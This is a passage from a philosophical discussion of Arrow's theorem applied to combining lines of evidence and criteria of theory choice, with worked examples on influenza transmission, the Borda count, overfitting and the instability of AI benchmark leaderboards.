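Stegenga and Menon distinguish two senses in which lines of evidence can be independent. They can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, or they can be probabilistically independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one result gives no further information about the other. The first kind of independence is not enough to make agreement count for more, though philosophers have often assumed it is. The two doctors are a counterexample, since the drugs are different and the reports are separate. Probabilistic independence is enough if it holds under each hypothesis, because the likelihood ratios then multiply, and when every ratio favours $H_1$, so does their product. A likelihoodist can therefore prove unanimity for modes that are independent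 in this sense. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, denies that probabilistic independence explains the kind of diversity that matters for robustness, but this does not affect the proof.

For a Bayesian who uses the difference measure, even independent modes do not guarantee unanimity. Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.5 for contact, 0.1 for droplets and 0.4 for airborne spread, and an experiment gives a result that has probability 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 under the three hypotheses. Contact rises by 0.11, to 0.61, and droplets by a little less than 0.10, so the experiment ranks contact above droplets. A second, independent mode whose result has the same three probabilities would give the same ranking on its own. Together, however, the two results leave contact at 0.61 and raise droplets to 0.31, a total gain of 0.21, so the combined evidence ranks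 droplets above contact. The difference measure tends to give larger gains to hypotheses that were already fairly probable, and a hypothesis that starts low may need several results before its gain exceeds theirs. Whether unanimity holds therefore depends on the account of support as well as on the modes.

One way to handle dependent modes is to merge them. The chief of medicine could treat both doctors' reports as a single mode, the record of the patient's treatment, which ranks death above survival. This removes the violation, but someone then has to work out what the two reports mean together, which the amalgamation rule was supposed to do. If all the evidence is interdependent, merging leaves only one mode and nothing to amalgamate.

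None of this makes dropping unanimity an attractive way to escape the theorem. A rule that takes only rankings has to give the same answer whenever all the modes favour $H_1$ over $H_2$, and unless there is some sign of dependence, $H_1$ is the sensible answer. The counterexamples are instead a reason not to rely on any such rule when modes are dependent.

### Total evidence

Stegenga defends non-dictatorship with a principle of Carnap's, which requires anyone estimating a probability to use all the available evidence. An investigator who attends to only one mode may miss evidence that defeats the conclusion drawn from it. Besides, an amalgamation rule is meant to take account of several modes, and would be unnecessary if one were enough. Stegenga holds that non-dictatorship is weaker than the requirement to consider all the evidence and follows logically from it.

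A dictator's strict rankings always prevail, but this can happen even when an investigator considers all the evidence, if the other evidence is always too weak to change the result. Suppose that whenever mode 1 favours one hypothesis over another, it does so by at least 100 to 1, and that three other modes, all independent, never favour anything by more than 4 to 1. Even if all three oppose mode 1, their combined ratio is at most 64 to 1. An investigator who multiplies all four ratios uses the total evidence and still sides with mode 1 whenever it has a strict ranking.

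Carnap's principle excludes a rule that ignores every mode except mode 1. It does not exclude a serial dictatorship, which uses the other modes whenever mode 1 ties two hypotheses. The theorem needs a condition that excludes serial dictatorships too, so the argument from total evidence is not enough to justify that condition. The better reason for non-dictatorship is that few modes are as decisive as mode 1 is in this example.

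### Fit with the data first

Okasha suggests that a strong empiricist might accept a dictator in theory choice. Empiricists have long held that fit with the data matters more than simplicity or scope, and that scientists should turn to the other criteria only when the data cannot decide, if at all. Okasha also cites the philosopher Ernan McMullin, who argued that accuracy is an end in itself, while the other criteria are valuable only as signs of accuracy. A moderate empiricist would use the other criteria to break ties, which makes the rule a serial dictatorship, while an extreme one would not use them at all.

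The moderate position avoids the theorem's impossibility result, because a serial dictatorship meets all the remaining conditions. This holds for any number of criteria, since each further criterion only breaks ties left by the earlier ones, as later letters do in alphabetical order.

The first of Okasha's two objections is that the order of the tie-breakers is arbitrary. If theories A and B fit the data equally well, but A is simpler and B has greater scope, then which theory ranks higher depends on which criterion comes next. This problem doesn't arise with only two criteria, but Kuhn had five, and with accuracy first, the other four can follow in 24 different orders. Kuhn's complaint that there are too many acceptable rules then applies to the tie-breakers.

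If we measure fit exactly, two theories will almost never tie, so the moderate empiricist's tie-breakers will rarely apply and the rule will hardly differ from the extreme one. We could treat small differences in fit as ties, but this can bring the cycle back. Suppose that theories A, B and C have average errors of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8, that differences below 0.5 count as ties, and that C is the simplest theory and A the most complicated. Then C beats B on simplicity, B beats A on simplicity, and A beats C on fit. Small differences add up to a large one, as they do in Baumann's second example. Rounding every error to the nearest whole number would avoid the cycle, since A and B would tie at 1 and C would get 2, but the rule would then ignore the gap of 0.4 between A and B while counting the equal gap between B and C.

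Okasha's other objection, which he considers more important, is that data contain noise. Suppose ten measurements scatter around a straight line. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten points, so it fits better than the line. But it matches the random errors as well as the underlying trend, so it is likely to predict the next measurement badly. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. Adding a parameter to a model can never make its best fit worse, so a rule that puts fit first will keep choosing the more complicated model as long as each added parameter improves the fit even slightly.

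Statistical methods for choosing between models avoid this by making fit compete with simplicity. The Akaike information criterion, for which Stegenga gives the formula in his 2015 reply to Okasha, scores a model as

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L,$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $L$ is the likelihood of the best-fitting version of the model. Lower scores are better. If a model with two parameters has $\ln L = -50$ and a model with six has $\ln L = -48$, their scores are 104 and 108. The larger model makes the data about seven times as probable, but the simpler one wins, because four extra parameters have to make the data more than 55 times as probable to be worth including. With a large enough improvement in fit, the result would go the other way. Neither criterion is a dictator, but the calculation requires numbers for both, and rankings would not be enough.

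Overfitting is a reason for an empiricist to keep non-dictatorship. Someone who values data only for predicting further data should sometimes prefer the theory that fits the existing data less well.

### Fruitfulness as the dictator

In *Experimentation versus Theory Choice*, Weber proposes a different dictator, fruitfulness, which he equates with the capacity to solve problems. He reads Kuhn as holding that fruitfulness ultimately determines what a scientific community adopts. Like Lehtinen, Weber sees no reason for science to copy the equal votes of a democracy.

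On this account, individual scientists may weigh the criteria however they like, but journals, funders and tenure committees reward solved problems and have little interest in failed attempts. A fruitful theory therefore generates more and more work, while one that solves few problems falls out of use, even if nobody decides that it is false. Weber's example is genetics in the early twentieth century. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues crossed thousands of mutant fruit flies and filled the leading journals with genetic maps and puzzling new cases. The rival biometric school of Karl Pearson and Raphael Weldon had more sophisticated mathematics but could not match this output. According to Weber, Morgan's approach attracted money and talented young people because it was productive, and any debate about how well the theories met methodological criteria had little to do with the outcome.

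Stegenga replies that non-dictatorship does not require equal weights. This answers Weber's point about democracy, but the social mechanism needs a separate answer. That mechanism explains which theories scientists keep working with, whereas an amalgamation rule should show which theory the evidence supports most. Scientists may keep working with a theory that is not the best supported, since a line of research may be productive partly because its experiments are quick and cheap.

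It is also doubtful that fruitfulness is the only criterion that matters in Weber's account. He accepts that scientists join a new approach for various reasons, which may include its simplicity or accuracy. An approach with more people working on it tends to solve more problems, so these other criteria can affect how fruitful a theory turns out to be. Weber answers a related objection by saying that scientists judge a solution by its similarity to earlier exemplary solutions, not by the criteria for theory choice. This explains how scientists recognise a solution, but it doesn't explain how many of them work on finding one.

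### Evidence hierarchies in medicine

Medicine's evidence hierarchies resemble a serial dictatorship of modes. They rank types of study by reliability, typically placing randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, above observational studies, and observational studies above expert opinion. Stegenga counts these hierarchies among the amalgamation functions already in use, and Lehtinen mentions medicine's preference for randomised trials as an example of a reason to weight modes unequally.

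Suppose a reviewer follows the highest level of evidence that favours one of two hypotheses over the other, and consults the next level only when the higher one is tied. If each level gives a single ranking of the hypotheses, this rule is a serial dictatorship. A level with no studies counts as a tie. The influenza evidence that Stegenga describes includes no randomised trials, so this reviewer would go straight to the lower levels.

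Okasha's complaint about arbitrary order has less force here than in theory choice. One reason to put randomised trials first is that they guard against pre-existing differences between the patients who receive a treatment and those who do not. But noise is just as serious a problem here. A small trial can favour the worse of two drugs by chance, and the reviewer would then have to follow it even if ten large observational studies favoured the other drug.

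In practice, hierarchies are usually less rigid than this. Guideline panels often mark down a badly run trial, or mark up an observational study that finds a very large effect, and evidence from a lower level can then prevail. Used this way, a hierarchy gives trials more weight without making them a dictator. A level also usually contains many studies, which may disagree. If three trials' rankings of three treatments together form a cycle, the reviewer still needs a rule for combining the trials, even if trials outrank all other evidence.

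## Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Stegenga calls independence by far the most complicated and controversial of the four conditions. It is also easy to misread, because people use the name for two different requirements.

Arrow's condition, which the theorem uses, keeps the list of hypotheses fixed and compares two profiles that agree on a pair. The other demand is that if the modes' rankings stay fixed, adding or removing a hypothesis must leave the combined order of the others unchanged. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI benchmarks combine rankings, calls this *stability*.

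The Borda count violates both. Suppose five modes rank three hypotheses, with two points for first place, one for second and none for last.

| | Three modes | Two modes | $H_1$ | $H_2$ | $H_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | $H_1, H_2, H_3$ | $H_2, H_3, H_1$ | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Second profile | $H_1, H_2, H_3$ | $H_2, H_1, H_3$ | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Without $H_3$ | $H_1, H_2$ | $H_2, H_1$ | 3 | 2 | – |

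In the first profile, $H_2$ beats $H_1$ by 7 points to 6. If the two modes on the right move $H_3$ to the bottom, $H_1$ wins by 8 to 7. All five modes still rank $H_1$ against $H_2$ as they did before, so the change of winner breaks Arrow's condition. The last row shows the count when nobody has proposed $H_3$. With one point for first place and none for second, $H_1$ wins by 3 to 2. Adding $H_3$ as in the first profile puts $H_2$ ahead, which breaks stability.

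A rule can also meet either demand without meeting the other. Suppose a rule follows one mode from the left-hand group when there are three hypotheses, and one from the right-hand group when there are two. It satisfies Arrow's condition on each list, but removing $H_3$ from the first profile reverses $H_1$ and $H_2$. Now suppose an investigator works out the Borda scores from the full list and crosses out hypotheses without recalculating. This rule is stable, since crossing out $H_3$ leaves the other scores unchanged and $H_2$ still leads by 7 to 6, but it gives different winners in the first and second profiles.

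### The blue-cheese model

Stegenga defends independence with an example from astronomy. An amalgamation rule ranks a heliocentric model of the solar system above an epicyclic one, and the epicyclic model above an eccentric one. Adding a blue-cheese model should not reverse the order of these three, wherever the new model ranks.

Lehtinen accepts that Stegenga defines Arrow's condition correctly and uses it correctly in the proof. But Lehtinen objects that this example and a similar one about ranking fruit both change the list of options, so they cannot support the condition the theorem needs. Lehtinen adds that other writers have made the same mistake, and cites a 1973 proof that Arrow's condition is logically independent of the kind that concerns changes in the list of options.

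Lehtinen is right about what the examples describe, but they still bear on Arrow's condition if the rule uses only the modes' rankings of the hypotheses on the list. Suppose each mode ranks $H_1$ and $H_2$ the same way in two profiles. Removing all the other hypotheses leaves the same rankings in both, so the rule must then give the same result for both. If the rule is stable, the removal did not change how it ordered $H_1$ and $H_2$ in either profile. It must therefore have ordered them the same way in both original profiles, as Arrow's condition requires.

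The Borda count with crossed-out hypotheses avoids this argument because it keeps using $H_3$'s position after $H_3$ has left the list. This works for a hypothesis that someone has proposed and then abandoned, but no mode can have ranked a hypothesis that nobody has thought of yet. So anyone who wants the order of two hypotheses to stay the same when new ones are proposed also has a reason to accept Arrow's condition.

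The example is weak mainly because it is so extreme. Nobody takes the blue-cheese model seriously, and the outcome Stegenga rules out reverses the entire order. It is much less obvious that adding a serious rival should never change the order of two other models.

### Splitting a hypothesis

Stegenga also describes a case where a change of order seems reasonable. Ecologists have long known that biodiversity and biological productivity are correlated, but not which causes which. Suppose there is one proposed mechanism for each direction. Given all the evidence, the mechanism by which biodiversity raises productivity has a probability of 0.6, and its rival has 0.4. Someone then proposes a second, equally plausible mechanism by which biodiversity could raise productivity. There is no new evidence about the direction of causation, so the two mechanisms must share the 0.6. The original mechanism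 drops to 0.3, below its rival's 0.4.

Stegenga replies that the investigator should not have given the whole 0.6 to one mechanism, because scientists have often come up with new ones. If the investigator had instead reserved half of each probability for mechanisms nobody has conceived of yet, the two known mechanisms would have started at 0.3 and 0.2. The new mechanism could then have taken its 0.3 from the reserve, and the original mechanism would have stayed ahead of the other known one. Stegenga concludes that justified violations of independence might be rare.

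This works only if the reserve is large. If the investigator had reserved only 0.1 of the 0.6 and 0.05 of the 0.4, the known mechanisms would start at 0.5 and 0.35. Even if the new mechanism received the whole reserve for its direction, the two equally plausible mechanisms there could have at most 0.3 each, which is less than 0.35, so the order would still reverse.

A better reply is that the numbers in this case are probabilities, whereas a confirmation ordering ranks hypotheses by how well the evidence supports them. For a likelihoodist, the order does not change, because the probability of the evidence under the original mechanism does not depend on whether anyone has proposed another. The order also stays the same on the difference measure, which measures support by the change in a hypothesis's probability. Suppose the evidence moves the probabilities of the two directions from 0.5 each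 to 0.6 and 0.4. If each direction has one mechanism, the original gains 0.1 and its rival loses 0.1. If two mechanisms share the first direction equally, each rises from 0.25 to 0.3, while the rival still loses 0.1. The original mechanism is now less probable than its rival, but the evidence still supports it better.

Splitting is a more serious problem for the Borda count. In the first profile of the five-mode example, $H_2$ leads $H_1$ by one point. Suppose someone divides $H_3$ into two variants, which every mode ranks next to each other in $H_3$'s old place. With four hypotheses, the places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and $H_2$ now leads by 12 to 9. Each further variant adds two points to the lead, because two modes rank all the variants between $H_2$ and $H_1$. An investigator could therefore strengthen $H_2$ by describing $H_3$ in finer detail. A majority vote between $H_1$ and $H_2$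 would favour $H_1$ by three to two, however many variants there were.

### Does independence waste information?

The main argument against Arrow's independence condition comes from the mathematician Donald Saari, and Lehtinen uses it against Stegenga. The theorem assumes that each mode's ordering is transitive, but a rule that satisfies independence must treat each pair of hypotheses separately, so it cannot use that transitivity.

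In the influenza cycle, the modes split two to one on every pair. Now imagine three inconsistent modes, two of which rank contact above droplet, droplet above airborne and airborne above contact, while the third ranks every pair the other way. The tally on each pair is the same as before, so majority voting returns the same cycle. In this imaginary case the cycle is a fair summary, since it matches two of the three modes. The pairwise tallies therefore do not show that every mode in the influenza case is consistent.

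In *Arrow's theorem and theory choice*, Rizza (2014) uses this to explain the theorem. Suppose a rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and we also apply it to criteria with cyclic rankings. If all the criteria have the same cycle, unanimity forces the rule to return that cycle. According to Rizza, Arrow's theorem shows that, unless the rule has a dictator, it will return the same cycle for some profile of consistent orderings, and so fails to distinguish consistent criteria from criteria that all share a cycle.

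Okasha had attributed the theorem to how little information rankings contain. Rizza replies that the rankings contain enough information and that independence stops the rule from using it. On this view, it is inconsistent to select criteria for judging theories and then ignore part of the information they provide. The remedy is to change the rule, which works even when scientists have only rankings. Okasha concedes that this may be so in the large-scale choices between theories that interested Kuhn.

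One of the two replacements for independence that Rizza considers applies the condition to triples. The rule must then order three theories the same way in two profiles only if every criterion orders all three the same way in both. With exactly three theories this is no restriction, because any function gives the same result for the same profile. Rizza calls the general version, which applies the condition to all the theories at once, a trivial solution, and notes that applying it to any smaller group brings the cycles back.

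The other replacement, Saari's, lets the overall ranking of two theories depend on how each criterion ranks them and on how many theories each criterion places between them. Saari calls this the *intensity* of the ranking, although it depends only on order. The Borda count meets the condition because the gap in points between two theories in a ranking is always one more than the number of theories between them. In the five-mode example, the two modes that favour $H_2$ over $H_1$ have one hypothesis between them in the first profile and none in the second, so the condition allows their overall ranking to change. A rule that gave 3, 1 and 0 points would not meet the condition, since moving up one place would be worth two points at the top of the ranking and only one at the bottom. Rizza reports that the Borda count is the only rule awarding points for places that satisfies this condition together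 with unanimity and non-dictatorship.

The argument explains well why the theorem holds. Whether it is also a reason to reject independence depends on whether the position of $H_3$ is relevant to the comparison of $H_1$ and $H_2$. A likelihoodist with exact numbers would say it is not, because the evidence from mode $i$ favours $H_2$ over $H_1$ by the ratio $p(e_i \mid H_2)/p(e_i \mid H_1)$, which does not involve $H_3$. The product of the ratios from several independent modes does not involve $H_3$ either.

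When the likelihood ratios are missing, the position of $H_3$ can be a clue to them. If a mode ranks the hypotheses $H_2, H_3, H_1$, its likelihood ratio for $H_2$ over $H_1$ is the ratio for $H_2$ over $H_3$ multiplied by the ratio for $H_3$ over $H_1$. Both of these are greater than 1, but they may be only slightly greater. If the three likelihoods are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, the mode favours $H_2$ over $H_1$ by just 1.04 to 1. Another mode might rank $H_1$ immediately above $H_2$ and favour it by 100 to 1. The Borda count would give $H_2$ a two-point lead over $H_1$ from the first mode, and $H_1$ only a one-point lead over $H_2$ from the second.

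So the clue is useful if the hypotheses are spread fairly evenly from well supported to badly supported, but misleading if they bunch together, as variants of a single idea usually do. There can therefore be good reasons to ignore information that a ranking contains, and Rizza's charge of inconsistency is too strong. Even so, a scientist who has only rankings, and no reason to think that the hypotheses are bunched, could sensibly use the Borda count. Stegenga points out that the Pacific nation of Kiribati elects politicians this way.

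### What happens in AI benchmarks

Artificial intelligence researchers often combine rankings and publish the data. Many benchmarks, which are sets of tests for comparing AI models, rank the models on each test and then merge the rankings. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat the tests as voters and the models as candidates, and prove a version of Arrow's theorem for benchmarks of this kind. Their independence condition applies to any two lists of models, even lists of different lengths, so it covers both Arrow's condition and stability.

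Most of these benchmarks use the *win rate*, the percentage of a model's comparisons with other models, across all tasks, that it wins. If there are no ties, this produces the same ranking as the Borda count. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks.

| | Four tasks | Three tasks | Two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| With D added | A, B, D, C | B, D, C, A | C, A, B, D |

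With three models, A and B tie at 10 wins each. After D arrives, B has 19 wins and A has 16, although no task has changed its ranking of A, B and C. (The paper's figure for A corresponds to 17 wins, a slip that does not affect the order.)

Zhang and Hardt examined how large the effect could be in practice, using eleven benchmarks that combine rankings of language models, code-writing models or image generators. For each benchmark, they ranked only the top fifth of the models, then searched for the set of other models whose addition would change that ranking most. In more than half of the benchmarks, they could move some model by at least half the greatest possible distance. But seven of the eleven benchmarks had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half the greatest distance was two places. These results are worst cases, because the search chose the additions for their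 effect.

Rankings tended to be less stable where the tasks disagreed more. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.61 when Zhang and Hardt measured instability by the share of pairs that changed order, and 0.50 when they measured it by the largest move. They also studied seven benchmarks that average the models' scores. Adding a model cannot change the order of the other models' averages, so for these benchmarks they instead replaced some of the correct answers with random ones. This shrinks the differences between models on the affected tasks, which has the same effect as giving those tasks less weight. The correlations in this test were even stronger, at 0.96 and 0.77.

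Gordienko and colleagues tested stability more directly, treating metrics instead of tasks as the voters. Their main data come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. For each subject, they ordered the 15 most accurate models by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding one more model changed the order among the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

In high-school world history, for example, the newcomer was a version of Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. But it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Opus, but not GPT-3.5, down a place on speed. Opus fell from third place overall to fifth, behind GPT-3.5 and another model it had beaten before. Fifteen models make 105 pairs, and a subject counts as unstable if even one pair reverses, so the figure of 44 out of 57 shows that instability is common in these rankings,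 but not that it is usually severe.

Similar effects occur on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score $\xi$ and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

$$\frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}.$$

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Leaderboard Hacking* that ranking models in this way implicitly follows the Borda count. Using a public dataset of over 100,000 votes on 55 models, they recalculated the scores after leaving out one family of models at a time, and found that a family's presence could shift another model by up to four places relative to the rest. They also left out single models, and found that 42% of models ranked at least one place higher because one particular other model was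 present.

Some of this is noise, since leaving out a model also discards all the votes on it. Fleisig and colleagues discarded an equal number of random votes instead, and this accounted for only part of the movement. For 38% of models, the presence or absence of one other model gave a bigger boost than the random removals did. If people's votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, leaving out a model would make the remaining scores less precise but would not shift them systematically. The larger boosts therefore suggest that the formula does not fully describe people's preferences.

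A ranking can also be fragile for reasons unrelated to independence. In *BenchScope* (2026), dropping one of six benchmarks from a combined ranking moved the leading model to fourth place, even though the dropped benchmark was almost redundant, with a correlation of 0.96 with one of the others. Giving the six benchmarks random weights changed the leader in 38% of 10,000 trials. Here the list of models stays the same while the set of voters, the benchmarks, changes, and neither Arrow's condition nor stability restricts that. The same difficulty arose with the three animal experiments on influenza, where the verdict depended on how one counted the modes.

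A benchmark can satisfy both Arrow's condition and stability by comparing models in pairs and following the majority of metrics, but this can produce cycles. Gordienko and colleagues looked for cycles among six metrics of accuracy, confidence, speed and length, taking three metrics and three models at a time, and found at least one in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects. In the formal logic subject, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

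That search shows that cycles exist in most subjects, but it does not show that a typical comparison contains one. In a separate test of 198,702 combinations of a subject, a set of models and a set of metrics, majority voting produced a consistent ordering 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The result depended heavily on the metrics. Majority voting always produced an ordering with three measures of accuracy, but did so in 80.84% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. It also failed more often with larger sets of models. With nine models and three metrics, it produced an ordering 80% of the time, while random rankings would do so 14% of the time.

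Gordienko and colleagues recommend reporting the majority ordering when there is one. Otherwise, they suggest looking for a single model that beats every other or, failing that, the smallest group of models that all beat every model outside the group. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository, with seven machine-learning methods ranked by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Majority voting gave a complete ordering on 40 datasets and a clear winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, it narrowed the seven methods to a shorter list.

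## Unrestricted domain: which sets of rankings can occur

The main reason to require an unrestricted domain is that investigators should choose the amalgamation rule before they have the results. Someone who chooses it afterwards can choose it for the answer it gives. Before anyone has run the experiments on influenza, they might produce any ranking of the three routes, so the rule has to work for all of them.

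In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) finds this reason in Arrow's work and adds another from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. Kolm's reason is that justifying a verdict by appeal to a rule requires considering what the rule would have returned if the rankings had been different. This holds even for someone who already knows the rankings.

### Rigid criteria

Both reasons assume that the rankings could have been different. The philosopher Michael Morreau objects that in theory choice some of them could not have been. If Copernicus's astronomy is simpler than Ptolemy's, that is a fact about the two theories, and no observation could have reversed it. Simplicity is therefore *rigid*, meaning that it can rank a given set of theories in only one way. *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* treats scope as rigid too, since general relativity has more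 scope than Newton's theory whatever the data. Accuracy is not rigid, because different data might have reversed the ranking.

Morreau's *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013) uses a toy model of science to show how few of the logically possible profiles can occur. Seven theories can be ordered in 47,293 ways, with ties allowed, so two criteria give more than 2.2 billion logically possible profiles. But the model has only 511 possible bodies of data. The data determine the ranking by fit, and the ranking by simplicity is fixed, so at most 511 profiles can occur.

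Even the possible rankings by fit are restricted. Every straight line is also a parabola whose squared term is zero, so the best parabola fits any data at least as well as the best line. With noisy data the parabola will almost always fit better, and a cubic better still, so fit and simplicity each rank these three models the same way for nearly any data. When only one profile can occur, a rule can easily satisfy Arrow's conditions, for instance by putting the parabola first, the line second and the cubic third. But a rule that uses only the rankings will then give the same answer whatever the data are. To choose sensibly, an investigator has to know how much the fit improves, which the Akaike criterion takes into account.

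Okasha accepts that some criteria are rigid, though he has some doubts about what makes a theory the same theory. The philosopher David Hull held that "Darwinian theory" names a line of descent among ideas rather than a fixed set of claims. If the same is true of Copernicus's theory, it could have developed differently, but Okasha is unsure whether it could have become less simple than Ptolemy's.

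Okasha rejects Morreau's conclusion that Arrow's theorem is no threat to theory choice. Unrestricted domain is a stronger assumption than the theorem needs. D'Antoni's proof, for example, excludes every profile with ties, and the impossibility still holds, so each smaller domain has to be investigated separately. Okasha considers the case where simplicity has one fixed ordering and accuracy can have any ordering. He knew of no published theorem that covered this case and called it an unresolved mathematical question.

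### A rule for one rigid criterion

Suppose, for example, that A is the simplest of three theories, B is the next simplest and C is the most complicated. A rule that always puts A first and ranks B and C by accuracy always produces an ordering, and it meets the other conditions too.

- *Unanimity.* If both criteria agree on a pair that includes A, they must favour A, and so does the rule. On B and C the rule follows accuracy, so it agrees with the two criteria whenever they agree with each other.
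- *Independence.* A is above B and C in every profile, and the order of B and C depends only on how accuracy ranks those two.
- *Non-dictatorship.* If accuracy ranks C above B, so does the rule, although B is simpler. If accuracy ranks B above A, the rule still puts A first.

Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, points out that the economists Sakai and Shimoji had already answered this question in 2006. They proved that Arrow's other conditions are consistent if one voter always ranks every option in one group above every option in another. A voter with a fixed ordering does this unless the ordering ties all the options.

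Nguyen also gives a general recipe, which builds on a suggestion by the economists Wulf Gaertner and John Weymark. The recipe splits the theories by simplicity into an upper and a lower block, and ranks the theories in one of the blocks by accuracy. This does not work in every case that Nguyen includes. If A is simplest and B and C are equally simple, the only strict rankings by simplicity put A above B and C. The rule always follows these rankings, so simplicity is a dictator. Nguyen's theorem still holds, because a different rule works, which puts B last in every profile and ranks A and C by accuracy. Unanimity never applies to B and C, since they tie on simplicity. But this rule would be hard to defend, because it puts C above B even when B is more accurate.

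Under all these rules, no pair is ever settled by weighing the criteria against each other. In the original example, simplicity alone decides A against B and A against C, and accuracy alone decides B against C. B still ranks below A however much more accurate it is. Some of this is unavoidable. Okasha reports a proof by Weymark that, with two criteria and no ties, every set of three theories contains at least one pair that a single criterion decides. Nguyen extends the result to any number of criteria, showing that in every set of three theories, either the rigid criterion decides at least one pair or some other criterion decides all three pairs.

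The rule also treats similar cases differently. If accuracy ranks C above B and B above A, then in both pairs the more accurate theory is the more complicated one. Yet the rule puts C above B, favouring accuracy, and A above B, favouring simplicity. A *neutral* rule would have to resolve every conflict between simplicity and accuracy in the same way, and this brings the impossibility back. Suppose accuracy has no ties. If one criterion always wins, it is a dictator. If every conflict produces a tie, the result is not always an ordering. When accuracy ranks B first, C second and A third, A ties with both B and C, but B ranks above C because both criteria favour it.

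Morreau proves a more general theorem of this kind. If every pattern in which the criteria could rank three theories occurs for some three theories in a domain, then no neutral rule satisfies both unanimity and non-dictatorship. The toy model contains such a domain, with 12 theories and 52 bodies of data, although simplicity is rigid throughout. Morreau sees no reason why fit and simplicity should have the same relative importance in ecology as in physics, but thinks we might expect scientists within one field to make similar choices in the same way. The rule that always puts A first does not treat similar cases in the same way even within a single choice.

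Nguyen suggests that block rules could help empiricists who want to put fit with the data first. The rule would use simplicity to put overcomplicated theories in the lower block, and accuracy to rank the rest. But it still overfits within the upper block. If that block contains polynomials up to the fourth degree, the rule will almost always choose a fourth-degree one, even if the true curve is a straight line. The result depends on where the investigator sets the boundary between the blocks, and hardly at all on the data.

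### Which rankings a test can produce

Stegenga's theorem is about modes of evidence, whose rankings depend on results that could have been different. For example, animal experiments that favour spread by contact could have favoured airborne spread. Morreau's objection therefore has less force here than in theory choice. Okasha makes a similar point about a Bayesian who ranks theories by prior probability and likelihood, neither of which is rigid.

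But a mode can have a restricted set of rankings without being rigid. Suppose a likelihoodist uses a test with two possible results, positive and negative, and each hypothesis gives a positive result a different probability. The more probable a hypothesis makes a positive result, the less probable it makes a negative one, so the two results give opposite rankings. With three hypotheses, the test can produce only two of the six strict orderings. Anyone who knows how it ranks one pair can work out which result occurred, and therefore how it ranks every other pair.

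If every mode is a test like this, two profiles that agree on one pair must be identical, so any way of combining the rankings satisfies independence. With three such tests, the Borda count satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, even if the tests rank the hypotheses in different orders, so that three positive results would produce the influenza cycle. This depends on each test having only two possible results.

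Measurements on a scale can restrict the rankings in another way. Suppose investigators estimate the typical distance between an infected person and the people who catch influenza from them. The contact hypothesis predicts 1 metre, the droplet hypothesis 2 metres and the airborne hypothesis 5 metres, with the same normally distributed error around each. The hypothesis whose prediction is closest to the result then has the highest likelihood.

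| Measured distance | Ranking by likelihood |
|---|---|
| 1.2 metres | contact, droplet, airborne |
| 2 metres | droplet, contact, airborne |
| 3.2 metres | droplet, airborne, contact |
| 5 metres | airborne, droplet, contact |

No result ranks droplet last, because its prediction lies between the other two. Rankings are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged along a line so that, in every ranking, options further away on each side of the top one rank lower. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority voting on pairs cannot then produce a cycle, as long as the number of voters is odd and there are no ties.

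With three hypotheses, the proof is short. In the influenza cycle, one majority of modes ranks airborne above contact, and another ranks contact above droplet. Any two majorities share at least one mode, so some mode must rank the routes airborne, contact, droplet. By the same reasoning, a cycle in the opposite direction requires a mode that ranks them contact, airborne, droplet. Both rankings put droplet last, so if no mode ranks droplet last, there is no cycle.

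Majority voting is therefore an acceptable rule when all the modes are single-peaked along the same line. This is most plausible when they all measure the same quantity. A mode that measures something else, such as how humidity affects infection, may arrange the routes in a different order, and then cycles can occur.

The assumption of equal error matters too. Suppose airborne spread predicts widely scattered distances, while contact and droplets predict precise ones. A result very close to 1 metre could then favour contact most and droplets least, because that result would be almost impossible under droplet spread but only fairly improbable under airborne spread.

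### Auxiliary assumptions

Cresto and Tajer (2020), in *Confirmational Holism and Theory Choice*, also reject unrestricted domain for evidence, but for a different reason. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that an experiment never tests a hypothesis by itself, only together with auxiliary assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. A mode therefore ranks combinations of a hypothesis and assumptions. Cresto and Tajer argue that this restricts the domain of any reasonable amalgamation rule, so that in typical examples Arrow's result does not hold. On their account, Duhem's point makes it possible to combine evidence, although philosophers usually see it as an obstacle to testing.

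Experiments on ferrets, for example, bear on human influenza only if the virus spreads among ferrets as it does among people. Pairing each of two routes, contact and airborne, with this assumption or its denial gives four combinations. Suppose that anyone who uses the ferret experiments has to take the assumption for granted. The experiments then always rank the two combinations that include it above the two that deny it. Sakai and Shimoji studied this kind of division. A rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions by using the ferret experiments to rank combinations from different groups and clinical evidence to rank those within the same group.

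As with simplicity, this rule has a drawback. It prevents any clinical evidence from counting against the assumption that ferrets are a good guide. A restriction on what one mode can rank is harmless only if the assumption behind it should be protected from contrary evidence in this way.

### How often majorities cycle

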